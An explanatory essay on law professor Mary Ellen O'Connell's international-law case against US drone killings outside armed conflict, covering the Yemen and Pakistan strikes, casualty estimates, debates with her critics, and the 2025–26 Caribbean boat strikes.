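# Mary Ellen O'Connell's legal case against drone killing and autonomous weapons

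## Who is Mary Ellen O'Connell, and what does she mean by armed conflict?

Mary Ellen O'Connell is a professor of international law at the University of Notre Dame. She studies when a state may use force and what its forces may do once they are fighting. Since the early 2000s she has argued that the United States may not kill terrorism suspects with combat drones (armed aircraft that a human operator flies remotely) in countries where there is no war. She has also called for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Her argument about drones depends on what counts as a war, or an "armed conflict" in current legal terms, and no treaty settles that question.

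O'Connell has held the Robert and Marion Short chair at Notre Dame's law school since 2005. Notre Dame Law School's *Mary Ellen O'Connell* also lists a professorship of international peace studies at the university's Kroc Institute. Earlier, she practised law with the Washington firm Covington & Burling. She taught military personnel for the US Defense Department in Garmisch-Partenkirchen, Germany, from 1995 to 1998, according to the Kroc Institute's *Mary Ellen O'Connell*. From 2005 to 2010 she chaired the Committee on the Use of Force of the International Law Association, a private body of international lawyers. Its reports do not bind states, but judges may consult them as they would other scholarship.

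### Three bodies of law

On O'Connell's account, a drone operator's right to fire on a suspect's car depends on where the car is. Suppose the suspect is a man whom American intelligence officers suspect of organising bombings for an armed group, and he is travelling with three passengers. The car could be on a road in southern Afghanistan in 2010, with American troops fighting the Taliban nearby, or on a road in a country at peace. O'Connell (2010), in *Lawful Use of Combat Drones*, described a real case like the second to a congressional subcommittee: in November 2002, a CIA drone fired on a car in a thinly populated part of Yemen and killed all six people in it.

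American forces need a right to use force in that country before the question of the man himself arises. The law on resort to force, or *jus ad bellum*, governs that right, and its main text is the UN Charter of 1945. Article 2(4) prohibits states from using force against one another. O'Connell (2010), in *Unlawful Killing with Combat Drones*, reads the article as covering all force above a minimal level, so a single shot across a border probably falls outside it, though it may break other rules. The Charter has two exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and under Article 51 a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs".

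O'Connell takes the conditions of self-defence largely from the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. There must have been an armed attack, meaning a significant use of force. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the judges held that low-level shipments of weapons did not amount to one. The state on whose territory the victim wants to fight must also be legally responsible for the attack, a condition known as attribution. In *Congo v. Uganda* (2005), Uganda had sent troops into Congo, from which armed groups had raided Uganda for years. The Court found that Uganda had violated the UN Charter, on O'Connell's reading because Congo did not control the groups. The judges did not decide what would follow from large-scale attacks by irregular forces, which leaves room for argument about an attack the size of 11 September 2001.

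Self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. The Charter mentions neither requirement, but the Court treated both as customary law in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. Necessity means that force must be a last resort and able to achieve the defensive purpose, and proportionality means that its scale must fit the attack. These conditions cause little difficulty for the car in Afghanistan, because American forces were there in 2010 at the Afghan government's invitation. In the country at peace, the United States would have to meet all of them, or rely on a Security Council resolution or the host government's agreement.

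Once an armed conflict exists, the law on the conduct of fighting applies. Lawyers also call it international humanitarian law, or *jus in bello*. Its main sources are the Hague and Geneva Conventions, the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions, and custom. Unlike peacetime law, it permits the operator of the drone over Afghanistan to kill an enemy fighter without warning him or trying to arrest him. The operator may not aim at civilians, unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting at the time. The strike must serve a real military purpose, which is what necessity means in this body of law. The harm the operator expects to any civilians among the passengers must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. This test is also called proportionality, but it is separate from the test of the same name for the overall scale of a state's self-defence.

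On the road in the country at peace, the same decision falls under the law-enforcement standard of human rights law. The UN's 1990 principles on police use of firearms allow officers to shoot at a person only to meet an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or in a few situations almost as grave, and only when milder means would not work. They may shoot to kill only "when strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". So the police have to stop the car and try to arrest the man. They may kill him if he reaches for a detonator, but the bombing he organised last month is grounds only for putting him on trial.

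Human rights law still applies in wartime. The International Court of Justice held in the same 1996 opinion that the right not to be arbitrarily killed continues during hostilities, but that the law on the conduct of fighting then determines which killings are arbitrary. Whether a killing is lawful can therefore depend on whether there is an armed conflict. *The Choice of Law Against Terrorism* (O'Connell, 2010) treats this as an ordinary choice-of-law question, which lawyers and judges routinely answer by looking at the facts.

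### The definition

In May 2005, the International Law Association asked O'Connell's committee to study the meaning of armed conflict in international law. It did so because the United States had claimed, after the attacks of 2001, that it was fighting a "global war on terror" and so had a belligerent's right to kill members of terrorist groups anywhere it found them. The committee's seventeen full members, from thirteen countries, found no treaty with a general definition, so they turned to custom, which lawyers establish from what states do and what states believe the law requires of them. They looked at hundreds of violent situations since 1945 and presented an initial report at the Association's meeting in Rio de Janeiro in 2008. The Association's *Final Report on the Meaning of Armed Conflict in International Law* (2010) kept the initial report's core finding that every armed conflict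 involves at least two things, organised armed groups and fighting of some intensity between them.

The committee set no numerical threshold for organisation or intensity. Signs of organisation include a command structure, military training, recruitment, communications and a supply system. Signs of intensity include the number of fighters, the weapons they use, how long the fighting lasts, and how many people it kills or displaces. A high level of one factor can make up for a low level of another. The smallest case the committee found was a thirty-hour battle at an Argentine military base, which the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights classed as an armed conflict in 1997. The attackers had planned and carried out a military operation against a military target, and government forces had fought them directly.

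Some deadlier or more alarming episodes did not count as armed conflict. In 2002 North and South Korean vessels exchanged fire for 21 minutes, a patrol boat sank and four South Korean sailors died, but people called it a clash or an incident. The US Marines who went into Los Angeles during the 1992 riots operated under police rules. The Mexican army did the same against drug gangs, which were well armed but were not fighting for the right to govern. The committee also concluded that a government cannot create an armed conflict by declaring one, because the test is what is actually happening.

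The intensity requirement is disputed for clashes between two states. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its commentary on the Geneva Conventions, treated any armed intervention between states as an armed conflict, however brief and however few the deaths, so that the Conventions would protect more people. O'Connell's committee found little state practice to support so low a threshold. This disagreement hardly affects her dispute with the US government, because al-Qaeda is not a state, and for fighting between a government and a non-state group the Red Cross also requires both organisation and a minimum of intensity.

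O'Connell concludes from the intensity requirement that an isolated terrorist attack is a crime, "regardless of how serious the consequences", as she told Congress. The committee supported this mostly with examples of how governments had behaved. When Britain joined the first of the 1977 protocols, it recorded its understanding that ordinary crimes, including acts of terrorism, do not constitute armed conflict. After attacks in Mumbai by terrorists based in Pakistan left 174 people dead in 2008, civil trials were under way in India and Pakistan within a year. Governments also used police methods after the bombings in London, Madrid and Bali.

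Unlike isolated attacks, a sustained campaign by an organised group can cross the threshold of armed conflict. The Supreme Court of Israel held in 2006 that an unceasing series of attacks had put Israel in a continuous armed conflict with terrorist organisations, and the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia has been willing to count terrorist acts as evidence of intensity. A government might therefore argue that al-Qaeda's attacks over the years form one campaign. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, rejected that kind of argument in 2006, saying that sporadic bombings in different places around the globe do not amount to an armed conflict. O'Connell takes the same position, which depends on the premise that fighting has a location.

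### How far the battlefield extends

O'Connell told Congress that the fighting in an armed conflict takes place within limited zones, and that it is permissible to kill enemy fighters only within those zones. In *Combatants and the Combat Zone* (2009), she calls such an area a conflict zone and distinguishes it from armed conflict. She argues that outside a conflict zone, the authorities must attempt an arrest and may aim to kill only a person who poses an immediate lethal threat and refuses to surrender.

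The difficulty for her is *Tadić*, the 1995 decision of the Yugoslavia tribunal from which most lawyers take the tests of organisation and intensity. The appeals judges described armed conflict between a state and a non-state group as protracted violence involving organised armed groups. In the same paragraph they held that humanitarian law applies in the whole territory of the warring states, or in an internal conflict in all the territory under a party's control, "whether or not actual combat takes place there". If the car had been in a quiet Afghan province, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest fighting, the law on the conduct of fighting would still have applied under *Tadić*, including its permission to kill enemy fighters without warning. And if killing is lawful only where there is already fighting, it is hard to see why an air force may bomb a barracks far behind the front in a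 war between states.

The International Law Association committee quoted the passage in a footnote about how armed conflicts end. Its own remarks on territory are cautious. It wrote that, as a general rule, armed conflict occurs where organised groups are fighting intensely, but that humanitarian law "may well extend beyond the area of actual fighting for certain purposes". Its example was a war crime at some distance from the battle. The committee added that states rarely recognise an armed conflict beyond the zone of intense fighting, and that it had done only preliminary research on the point. None of its five numbered conclusions deals with territory.

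The committee did quote Christopher Greenwood, a British judge on the International Court of Justice, who had written that a state may expand its area of operations only as far as self-defence makes necessary and proportionate. Greenwood's limit comes from the law on resort to force and depends on the circumstances, so it would allow a strike in the quiet province if the state's defence required one. O'Connell's rule is stricter, and the committee did not adopt it.

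Her separate concept of a conflict zone gives her an answer to *Tadić*. Humanitarian law can apply across a whole country, protecting prisoners and allowing courts to punish war crimes, even if the permission to kill does not extend as far. The judges in *Tadić* were deciding whether their tribunal could try a man for war crimes, and did not need to say where a soldier may shoot an enemy on sight. A British immigration tribunal drew a comparable distinction in 2008, in a case about Somali asylum seekers. It said it should try to identify both the area in which humanitarian law applied and, where feasible, the actual zone of conflict. This is a weak precedent because the case concerned who should receive refuge, and the Court of Appeal held the next year that humanitarian law was the wrong guide even to that question.

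O'Connell also has a practical reason. In a conflict zone, she writes, civilians leave or take precautions, while elsewhere they are living and working normally when the missile arrives. She also quoted to Congress the Red Cross's 2009 guidance on who may be attacked, which states that necessity and humanity may become decisive when armed forces operate against selected individuals in conditions comparable to peacetime policing. The guidance is a good argument for capturing the man in the quiet province if troops control the road, but it applies case by case and does not set a fixed boundary around the fighting.

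Her position is stronger for the car in the country at peace. *Tadić* covers the territory of warring states and, in internal conflicts, territory under a party's control, and a third country outside the war is neither. In 2011 the Red Cross rejected the idea that a fighter carries the conflict with him into a state that is not at war, because accepting it would mean recognising a "global battlefield". Andemariam reports this in *Editors' Picks*, an annotated reading list on the legal website Just Security, which also covers Jennifer Daskal, a former Justice Department lawyer and prominent critic of O'Connell's kind of limit. Daskal argued for a middle course in *The Geography of the Battlefield* (2013). By Andemariam's summary, she found the territorially restricted view poorly grounded in treaty law. She would allow killing outside zones of active hostilities, but only with evidence of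 an individual threat, no less harmful means that would work, and stronger procedural safeguards. Under her scheme, the operator might lawfully fire on the car in the country at peace if capture were impossible, even though the man posed no threat at that moment, whereas O'Connell would not allow the strike.

American officials rejected her limit. The Department of Justice's *Lawfulness of a Lethal Operation Directed Against a U.S. Citizen* (2011), a white paper on killing American citizens who are senior al-Qaeda leaders abroad, names O'Connell. In a passage that appears in Reason's *Obama's Power to Identify Combatants Is the Power of Life and Death*, the department's lawyers dismissed her argument because "there is little judicial or other authoritative precedent" on the question. Precedent was indeed scarce, but that also left the government with little authority for its own position.

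## Why does she say drone strikes away from battlefields are unlawful?

On 28 April 2010 O'Connell testified before a House subcommittee examining whether American drone strikes were legal. She said the single most important rule for using drones was to keep them on the battlefield, and that the United States was breaking it "more often than not".

She does not object to drones themselves. American forces first used armed drones in the fighting in Afghanistan that began in October 2001, and she told the subcommittee that the forces were still using them lawfully there. She thought drones could protect civilians on a battlefield better than high-altitude bombers or long-range artillery, because drones can fly low and their cameras pick up detail.

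O'Connell objects to the use of missiles away from battlefields. Police officers generally have to warn a suspect before they shoot, which a drone operator cannot do. Missiles also kill people near the target. In her debate paper *Drones under International Law*, O'Connell (2010) added that police law has no equivalent of wartime proportionality, so officers may not accept bystanders' deaths in order to kill a suspect. This is why, she wrote, police forces do not use bombers or rocket launchers even against very dangerous criminals.

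Her claim that drones "cannot" comply with police rules is slightly too strong. If a man were driving a truck bomb towards a market along an empty road, with no police nearby, a missile strike might be strictly unavoidable to protect life. But most of the strikes she was discussing were not responses to such emergencies, since the CIA was working from a list of names.

Her main example is the strike of 3 November 2002, when CIA officers based in Djibouti fired laser-guided Hellfire missiles at a car in Yemen and killed six people. The US Air Force operated American drones at the time, but it doubted whether it was legal to attack where there was no armed conflict, so the CIA carried out the strike. American officials said that one of the dead was a suspected al-Qaeda "lieutenant". Another was an American citizen in his early twenties. In January 2003 the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial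 killing called the strike "a clear case of extrajudicial killing". The United States replied that the law of armed conflict governed its actions and that the UN Commission on Human Rights had no mandate to examine them.

Yemen's government was not using military force anywhere in the country that day, so O'Connell applies the law-enforcement standard, which the strike plainly fails. The American government has offered several reasons for applying a different standard.

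### A war with al-Qaeda

The Bush administration defended the Yemen strike as part of a global war on terror. A serious case for that view is that the attacks of September 2001 did as much damage as a military assault, and that the organised group that planned them meant to attack again. If its members could no longer be targeted under the laws of war once they left Afghanistan, they would be safest where the local police were weakest.

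O'Connell answered that armed conflict "is a real thing". Al-Qaeda had members in countries including Canada, France, Germany and Indonesia, but none of those governments thought it was at war with them. In the United States, ordinary courts were trying terrorism suspects and nobody had declared martial law. She also argued that calling terrorists combatants raises them to the level of American soldiers, and she quoted Ronald Reagan's 1987 warning against granting combatant status to irregular forces. His warning is doubtful support for her argument, because he was objecting to legal privileges for such fighters, and a government can deny them those privileges while still claiming the right to attack them.

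In March 2010 Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser under President Obama, narrowed the argument from a global war to an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, the Taliban and associated forces. His version had a specific enemy, and the fighting in Afghanistan easily met O'Connell's own test of intensity. The government could also cite *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), in which the Supreme Court applied a Geneva Conventions provision on armed conflicts "not of an international character" to the conflict with al-Qaeda.

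To O'Connell, this was a new label for the same conduct, killing without warning far from any battlefield. *Hamdan* does not settle whether such killing is lawful. Salim Hamdan, Osama bin Laden's driver, was captured in Afghanistan, and the justices had to decide how the government could try him, not whether it could have killed him in Yemen. Even if a conflict with al-Qaeda existed, the United States would still have needed a right to use force inside each country where it struck, and the government relied on self-defence for that right.

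### Self-defence and the International Court of Justice

Both administrations argued that the 2001 attacks and the terrorism before and after them entitled the United States to kill al-Qaeda members wherever it found them. In her study of the Pakistan strikes, O'Connell tests this claim against three judgments of the International Court of Justice.

Under *Nicaragua*, a state that has suffered less than an armed attack must respond without force, for instance with economic sanctions. *Oil Platforms* (2003) concerned Iranian platforms in the Gulf that the US Navy had destroyed in the 1980s after attacks on shipping. The Court found that the attacks on shipping, "even taken cumulatively", did not amount to an armed attack on the United States. O'Connell relies on the case to show how high the threshold is, but the phrase also helps the US government a little, because the judges were willing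 to consider the incidents together and a deadlier series might therefore qualify. The government hardly needs that argument for the attacks of 2001, since the Security Council linked them to the right of self-defence in Resolution 1368, and O'Connell accepts that they could give rise to it.

Her case therefore depends more on attribution, for which she cites *Congo v. Uganda*. The judges found that neither government had been able to stop the rebels raiding Uganda, and that Congo's inaction did not amount to tolerating them. O'Connell concludes that a government's failure or inability to control militants gives their victims no right to cross the border. She says Uganda should have defended itself on its own side.

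American officials argue instead that a state may use force against a group on foreign soil if the government there is "unable or unwilling" to deal with the threat. Article 51 refers to an armed attack without specifying that a state must have carried it out. It also seems harsh to tell a country that it must endure attacks because the attackers chose to operate from a weak state. O'Connell replies that the law on resort to force has no rule about a government's "capacity", and that a state that has attacked nobody should not have foreign missiles landing on its villages.

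*Congo v. Uganda* supports her only partly. The raids had killed dozens of people rather than hundreds or thousands, and the Court did not decide how the law applies to large-scale attacks. O'Connell predicts a different result for those, because their size would indicate that Congo had either consented to them or lost control of the territory. If losing control is enough to make a state responsible, her test comes close to the American one in the gravest cases. It is still much stricter in ordinary cases. Where a government has failed to act with due diligence, or where there is no government, as in Somalia in 2010, she would allow at most foreign police operations.

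The government could also say that it was preventing future attacks. Al-Qaeda plotted in secret, and a state that waits for a bombing to start will usually be too late. In the October debate, O'Connell answered that a state needs evidence of an armed attack that is actually occurring, not just of plots. In her Pakistan study, finished that July, she was less strict and allowed that a state may anticipate an attack "in some circumstances". She also holds that force used long after an attack is unlawful reprisal, not defence. Her model of lawful self-defence is the liberation of Kuwait in 1991, when everyone knew who had invaded and the occupation was still going on. A terrorist attack is usually over before anyone knows who ordered it, so on her view a state may almost never use military force against a small terrorist group abroad. She accepts this because she regards such groups as a matter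 for the police, though the rule is hardest to defend where no police force can reach them.

### Consent, and the case of Pakistan

Yemen apparently gave tacit consent to the 2002 strike. On the usual view, consent removes the problem under the UN Charter, since a state that agrees to foreign force on its territory has not been wronged. O'Connell replies that a government can consent only to what it could lawfully do itself. Human rights law forbids a government to use military force at home unless it faces an organised armed group that is using significant force. Yemen could not lawfully have fired missiles at the car, so it could not authorise the CIA to do so.

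This is her most persuasive answer, because consent settles matters between two governments, but the right to life belonged to the six people in the car. The answer applies only if there is no armed conflict in the country. By 2010 Yemen was using military force against militants in two parts of its territory and could have invited American help. O'Connell objected that the American strikes of that period were not part of Yemen's campaigns.

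O'Connell's view of the US drone strikes in Pakistan, which began in 2004, depends on whether there was armed conflict there at the time. She argues that there was no such conflict until 2009 and that the government was trying to avoid one, so even its express consent would not have made the strikes lawful. Then a Taliban group tried to take over Buner Province, and in the spring of 2009 the Pakistani army drove it back in fighting that "plainly amounted to armed conflict". From then on, Pakistan could have invited the United States to join the fighting, as Afghanistan had done.

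O'Connell found no such invitation from Pakistan. Its president protested against some strikes, while the army or the intelligence services reportedly helped with others, and the drones apparently took off from Pakistani airfields. Some strikes seem to have hit groups allied with the government. O'Connell again cites *Congo v. Uganda*. Congo had originally asked for Ugandan troops, but the Court held that Uganda broke the law by keeping them there after Congo indirectly signalled that they should leave. She argues that Pakistan's protests would likewise have withdrawn any implied consent.

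O'Connell warns that the United States would struggle to prove a secret agreement in court, but such an agreement may still count as consent. In November 2010 an anonymous Pakistani intelligence source told American reporters that Pakistan had permitted some drone operations and refused a request to expand them. If the source was right, some strikes after the spring of 2009 took place during an armed conflict and with some form of Pakistani consent. O'Connell would still require them to be part of Pakistan's own military operations. She doubted that strikes in the summer of 2010 met this requirement, because Pakistani troops appeared to have stopped fighting to help flood victims.

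The United States had a better argument about militants who crossed from Pakistan to attack its troops in Afghanistan, because they were taking part in a real armed conflict. One proposed justification was hot pursuit, but O'Connell points out that this right exists only at sea, where coastal police may chase a suspect's vessel to arrest him. Otherwise she gives the same answer she draws from Uganda's case, that American forces had to confront the militants on the Afghan side of the border. She adds that the strikes probably failed the test of necessity, but their effects were disputed, and lawyers cannot settle that dispute from the Charter. David Kilcullen, a counter-terrorism expert, had told Congress in 2009 that anger at the strikes was uniting Pakistanis around the extremists, while Leon Panetta, the director of the CIA, called them "the only game in town" for disrupting al-Qaeda's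 leadership.

### The debate with Kenneth Anderson

O'Connell's opponent in October 2010 was Kenneth Anderson, an American law professor who defended a broader right to use force. According to O'Connell, he appealed to state practice, arguing that customary law can change if enough states strike terrorists abroad believing that the law allows it.

She had two replies. First, all UN member states reconfirmed the Charter's rules on force at the 2005 World Summit, which she considers far better evidence of what governments believe than the conduct of a few. Second, the United States had argued in 1984 that the ban on force in Article 2(4) is a peremptory norm, a rule that neither later custom nor a new treaty can override, so any contrary practice is a violation.

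Neither reply quite settles the matter, because a defender of the strikes can argue that state practice shows what "armed attack" means without claiming that new rules have replaced the Charter. Practice is normally used this way to interpret treaties. Governments can reaffirm Article 51 and still disagree about whether it covers al-Qaeda. O'Connell has better authority on attribution, where she counts at least five International Court of Justice cases on her side.

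She also quoted Anderson's own 2009 statement that "the international law community does not accept targeted killings even against al Qaeda". This makes it harder to claim that a new custom had gained general acceptance, although Anderson was describing an opinion he did not share and was not conceding a point about the law.

In her best-known point in the debate, O'Connell argued that if the United States may kill members of al-Qaeda wherever they are, it may kill them in Germany, Canada, France or Britain, where some of them live. Anderson and Koh avoided this result by saying that the decision would depend on factors such as the foreign government's capacity to act. O'Connell answered that the same law on the use of force applies to weak and strong states, so anyone who claims a right to bomb Yemen must also claim a right to bomb Germany.

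The argument succeeds against the idea that membership of al-Qaeda is enough to make a person a target anywhere, but it is less effective against the "unable or unwilling" test. O'Connell herself insists that self-defence must be necessary, and a missile is not necessary where the German police will make an arrest. The same rule would then apply to Germany and Yemen, with different results because the available alternatives differ. Someone who takes this line must still accept that the United States could strike in Germany if the German government refused to stop a man preparing an attack. Many people would find that alarming, but it is not absurd. O'Connell needs the requirement of attribution to rule out such a strike altogether.

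### The boat strikes since 2025

On 2 September 2025 American forces destroyed a speedboat in the Caribbean and killed eleven people whom the government accused of smuggling drugs for Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. O'Connell applied the same test within days, in an op-ed that Salon reprinted as *US obliteration of Caribbean boat was a clear violation of international law* (2025). She wrote that even if all eleven belonged to the gang, they had the same right to life as any other criminal suspects, because there was no intense fighting between organised armed groups. The US Coast Guard already had agreements with Caribbean states for stopping such boats. She traced the practice back to the drone killings of 2002 and judged the new strike worse, because the earlier ones had some connection, though not a sufficient one, to the war in Afghanistan.

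She has been careful not to blame targeted killing on one president. She told America Magazine that it "was never lawful", and the magazine reported her view that the practice went back to the Clinton administration. She asked how the White House would react if China's president made up facts about people on a boat in the Caribbean and fired a missile at them. The Observer (2025), a student newspaper at Notre Dame, quoted her as writing that the law does not allow military force against people suspected of "any crimes, from terrorism to drug smuggling". By December 2025 she was writing of "summary executions" in a "phony war".

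The government answered with most of the legal arguments it had used for al-Qaeda. According to *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels* (2026), a report in the American Journal of International Law, the government told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. It called the smugglers "unlawful combatants" and their trade an armed attack. President Trump cited tens of thousands of deaths and the "inability or unwillingness of some states in the region" to act, and American diplomats invoked Article 51 at the UN. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that seizing boats had not worked because the cartels allowed for losing 2 per cent of their cargo.

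These arguments are much weaker at sea than they were in Yemen or Pakistan. As the journal's report notes, an armed attack requires physical force, and smuggling cocaine is not force, however many people the drug kills. The "unable or unwilling" test is meant to justify action on another state's territory, but the boats were in international waters. The administration also told Congress that the strikes did not amount to "hostilities" under the law that limits how long a president may fight without its approval, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the smugglers were combatants in a war.

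Lawyers outside the administration overwhelmingly reject its position on strikes against smugglers, but this does not prove O'Connell right about al-Qaeda, because someone can oppose those strikes and still accept strikes on a group that has carried out mass killings. There is better support for her claim that the earlier killings prepared the way for the strikes on smugglers. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, called the cartels "the 'Al Qaeda' of our hemisphere" and promised to treat them the same way.

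The full legal reasoning is in a secret opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Officials told The Intercept (2025) that the opinion treats the drugs themselves as lawful military targets because selling them pays for the cartels' side of the supposed war. In September 2026 a federal judge in New York found that the Defense Department had used the opinion as its effective law on the strikes, and ordered the government to let him read it in private (ACLU, *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale*, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union, which had sued for the document, was still arguing for its release in late November (Kalmbacher, *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses*, 2026). By 1 December the campaign had destroyed at least 81 vessels and killed at least 249 people, according to *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed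 at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026).

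## Who was killed in Pakistan, and does distance make killing easier?

The United States published no figures on its drone strikes in Pakistan, so both critics and defenders relied on outside estimates. In her study of the strikes from 2004 to 2009, O'Connell used two of these estimates to argue that the CIA was killing dozens of people for each one it meant to kill.

### Counting the dead

The counter-terrorism experts David Kilcullen and Andrew Exum made the first estimate. They wrote in the New York Times in May 2009 that strikes since 2006 had killed 700 people for 14 intended targets, or 50 to 1. Kilcullen had already urged Congress to call off the strikes. One of O'Connell's research assistants checked the numbers against public websites and agreed with the estimate.

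Peter Bergen and Katherine Tiedemann of the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, published the second count in October 2009. They counted 82 strikes since 2006 and between 750 and 1,000 deaths, including about 20 leaders of al-Qaeda, the Taliban and allied groups. In one passage O'Connell treats that total as if it excluded the leaders, which gives about 38 to 50 other deaths for each leader. Subtracting the leaders first gives 36.5 to 49, so the slip makes little difference.

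Other counts give a far lower share of civilians. The Long War Journal, a website that follows the fighting against Islamist militants, put civilians at 10 per cent of the dead, and its later figures were lower. Barnidge (2012), in *A Qualified Defense of American Drone Attacks in Northwest Pakistan*, reports its running total since 2006 as 138 civilians and 2,195 militants, or about 6 per cent civilians. He also reports a fuller February 2010 study by Bergen and Tiedemann, who counted 114 strikes since 2004 and between 830 and 1,210 deaths. They classed 550 to 850 of the dead as militants. By their count, civilians made up slightly more than 30 per cent of the dead overall and slightly less than 25 per cent in 2009.

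Bergen and Tiedemann's work therefore supports both a ratio of around forty to one and a finding that the strikes killed about two militants for every civilian. The first figure compares everyone else who died, including ordinary fighters, with the leaders killed. If 30 per cent of the 750 to 1,000 people in their earlier count were civilians, the strikes killed 11 to 15 civilians for each leader, far fewer than fifty.

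All of these numbers are uncertain. The two governments kept journalists out of the border region, and the militants wore no uniforms and lived among civilians. Bergen and Tiedemann acknowledged that officials had a motive to claim that all the dead were militants, and that militants had a motive to claim they were all civilians. Barnidge adds that the people who compile such counts rarely define "civilian" carefully. Much of the difference between 6 and 30 per cent probably comes from different guesses about whether the same people were civilians.

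O'Connell rejects the lower figures because American officials had detailed information about the leaders on their list and very little about anyone else. She thinks it more accurate to count the people they meant to kill and those they did not, whom she calls unintended victims. She quotes a comparison of the view through a drone's camera to looking through a soda straw. In Afghanistan the Air Force could send special operations teams to check what a crew had seen, but in Pakistan the CIA depended on local informants with a reputation for inaccuracy. On 23 January 2009, in one of the first two CIA strikes under President Obama, a drone hit the wrong house in South Waziristan. It killed the family of a pro-government tribal leader, including three children.

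### Fifty to one and the test of proportionality

"Unintended victims" fairly describes what outsiders could count, but O'Connell does not always use the term. When she discusses proportionality, she calls the victims civilians: "Fifty civilians killed for one suspected combatant killed" is, she writes, a textbook violation. She explains in a footnote that there was no armed conflict in Pakistan before the spring of 2009, and that "outside of armed conflict everyone is a civilian".

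O'Connell's argument uses a peacetime definition of a civilian but a wartime test, proportionality. The fifty-to-one estimate covers 2006 to early 2009, and almost all of that falls in the period when she says there was no armed conflict. If she is right, everyone killed was a civilian, but the wartime test of proportionality did not apply. The law-enforcement standard applied instead, and a strike could violate it even if it killed only its target. If there was an armed conflict, proportionality applied, but members of an organised armed group who had a continuing role in the fighting were lawful targets, and their deaths do not count as civilian harm.

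Even an accurate count of civilian deaths would not show whether the strikes were proportionate, because the legal test compares civilian harm with military advantage, not with the number of targets. A missile that kills five civilians and one fighter may be unlawful if the fighter is junior but lawful if he is a commander killed just before a large attack. Barnidge points out that the law prescribes no ratio and requires a separate judgment on each attack. O'Connell herself writes that proportionality is "not just a matter of numbers", and that it matters whether the victims are children, elderly or at home.

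The rule on doubt gives her a better argument. Under the Red Cross's 2009 guidance, attackers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian should presume that he is, though they need only the certainty they can reasonably achieve in the circumstances. If a drone crew could identify one man in a house and knew nothing about the other ten, they should have treated those ten as civilians when they weighed the attack. Learning afterwards that some of them were fighters would be no defence. The number of unintended victims is therefore relevant if the CIA knew as little about them as she believes. The public evidence supports her in some cases, such as the January 2009 strike on the wrong house, but it does not show what the CIA knew before most of the strikes.

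### The strike on Baitullah Mehsud

More is known about the August 2009 attack that killed Baitullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban. Mehsud, who had diabetes and a kidney complaint, was on the roof of his in-laws' house in South Waziristan at night. American officials said they could see him receiving an intravenous transfusion, apparently from an uncle who was a medic. The missiles also killed his wife, her parents, and eight men whom reports described as seven bodyguards and a lieutenant.

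O'Connell writes that the strike killed twelve people for one intended target. Her list of the twelve includes Mehsud, so there were eleven unintended victims, eight of whom were probably members of his armed group. She concedes that the Red Cross's guidance might allow an attack on the eight if they had a continuing combat function, but says that without such information the United States should have treated them as civilians. If they were armed men guarding a Taliban commander, there seems to be little doubt about their status. The three relatives were clearly civilians, and the uncle may also have been a civilian victim, though reports differ on whether he died.

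Barnidge weighs the civilian deaths against the importance of the target, who led one of the main groups fighting the Pakistani state. The allegations he lists against the man include supporting the insurgency in Afghanistan and taking part in the bombing of the Marriott Hotel in Islamabad and the assassination of former prime minister Benazir Bhutto. Barnidge concludes that the strike seems to have been proportionate even though its planners could foresee civilian deaths, and he admits that this is as much an ethical judgment as a legal one. His conclusion is more convincing than O'Connell's once the guards are left out of the civilian total.

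The number of attempts supports a stronger objection. O'Connell cites Jane Mayer of the New Yorker, who reported that the United States had tried as many as sixteen times to kill Mehsud with drones. After repeated misses, planners should give less weight to the advantage of killing him, because the next missile will probably miss him too but still kill the people near the explosion. The public record on the earlier attempts is too thin to show whether planners did so.

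O'Connell also asks whether Mehsud was *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. The law forbids attacking a person left defenceless by wounds or sickness. She does not claim to know that he was defenceless, and she allows that he might still have been giving orders by telephone. Barnidge replies that sickness protects a person only if he cannot defend himself and abstains from hostile acts. That is a good answer, since a man on a drip can still give orders. Barnidge also thinks it reasonable to conclude that Mehsud was discussing military matters with his men at the time, but his only evidence is the company Mehsud kept. He further argues that an attack aimed only at the guards might have been lawful, with Mehsud and his family as incidental casualties. Nobody planned such an attack, so this argument does little to justify the one that took place.

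An attacker must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. O'Connell's examples are giving a warning, never attacking homes, and attacking only at night in open spaces. She found no evidence that the United States was taking any of these precautions in Pakistan. A warning would have let Mehsud escape, so it was hardly feasible. Avoiding houses is a more practical demand. General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander in Afghanistan, ordered especially tight limits on air strikes against houses where insurgents were sheltering, because civilian deaths could lose the war. He gave that order in June 2009, two months before the CIA fired on a family home across the border in Pakistan.

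Philip Alston, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, asked governments to explain publicly why they killed a suspect when they might have captured him, and what safeguards they used. Barnidge answers that humanitarian law does not require a state to reveal its tactics. He may well be right, but because the campaign is secret, neither he nor O'Connell can show whether the CIA took precautions.

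### The CIA officers

When a soldier kills an enemy fighter within the laws of war, the enemy's courts may not try him for murder. Lawyers call this the combatant's privilege. O'Connell argues that CIA officers do not have it, because they are not in the armed forces, wear no uniform and do not answer to the military chain of command. In her view, they are unlawful combatants, like the militants they attack, and a court could convict them of ordinary crimes.

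Barnidge agrees that CIA officers lack the privilege, and he accepts the uncomfortable consequence that the Taliban could lawfully attack officers who take part in strikes and the CIA facilities that support them. But humanitarian law only withholds protection from civilians who fight and does not forbid them to do so, so an otherwise lawful strike does not become a war crime because a CIA officer ordered it. Another difficulty for O'Connell's point is that she classes the fighting in Pakistan as an internal conflict, while the Red Cross study of customary law that she cites associates the right to combatant status with conflicts between states.

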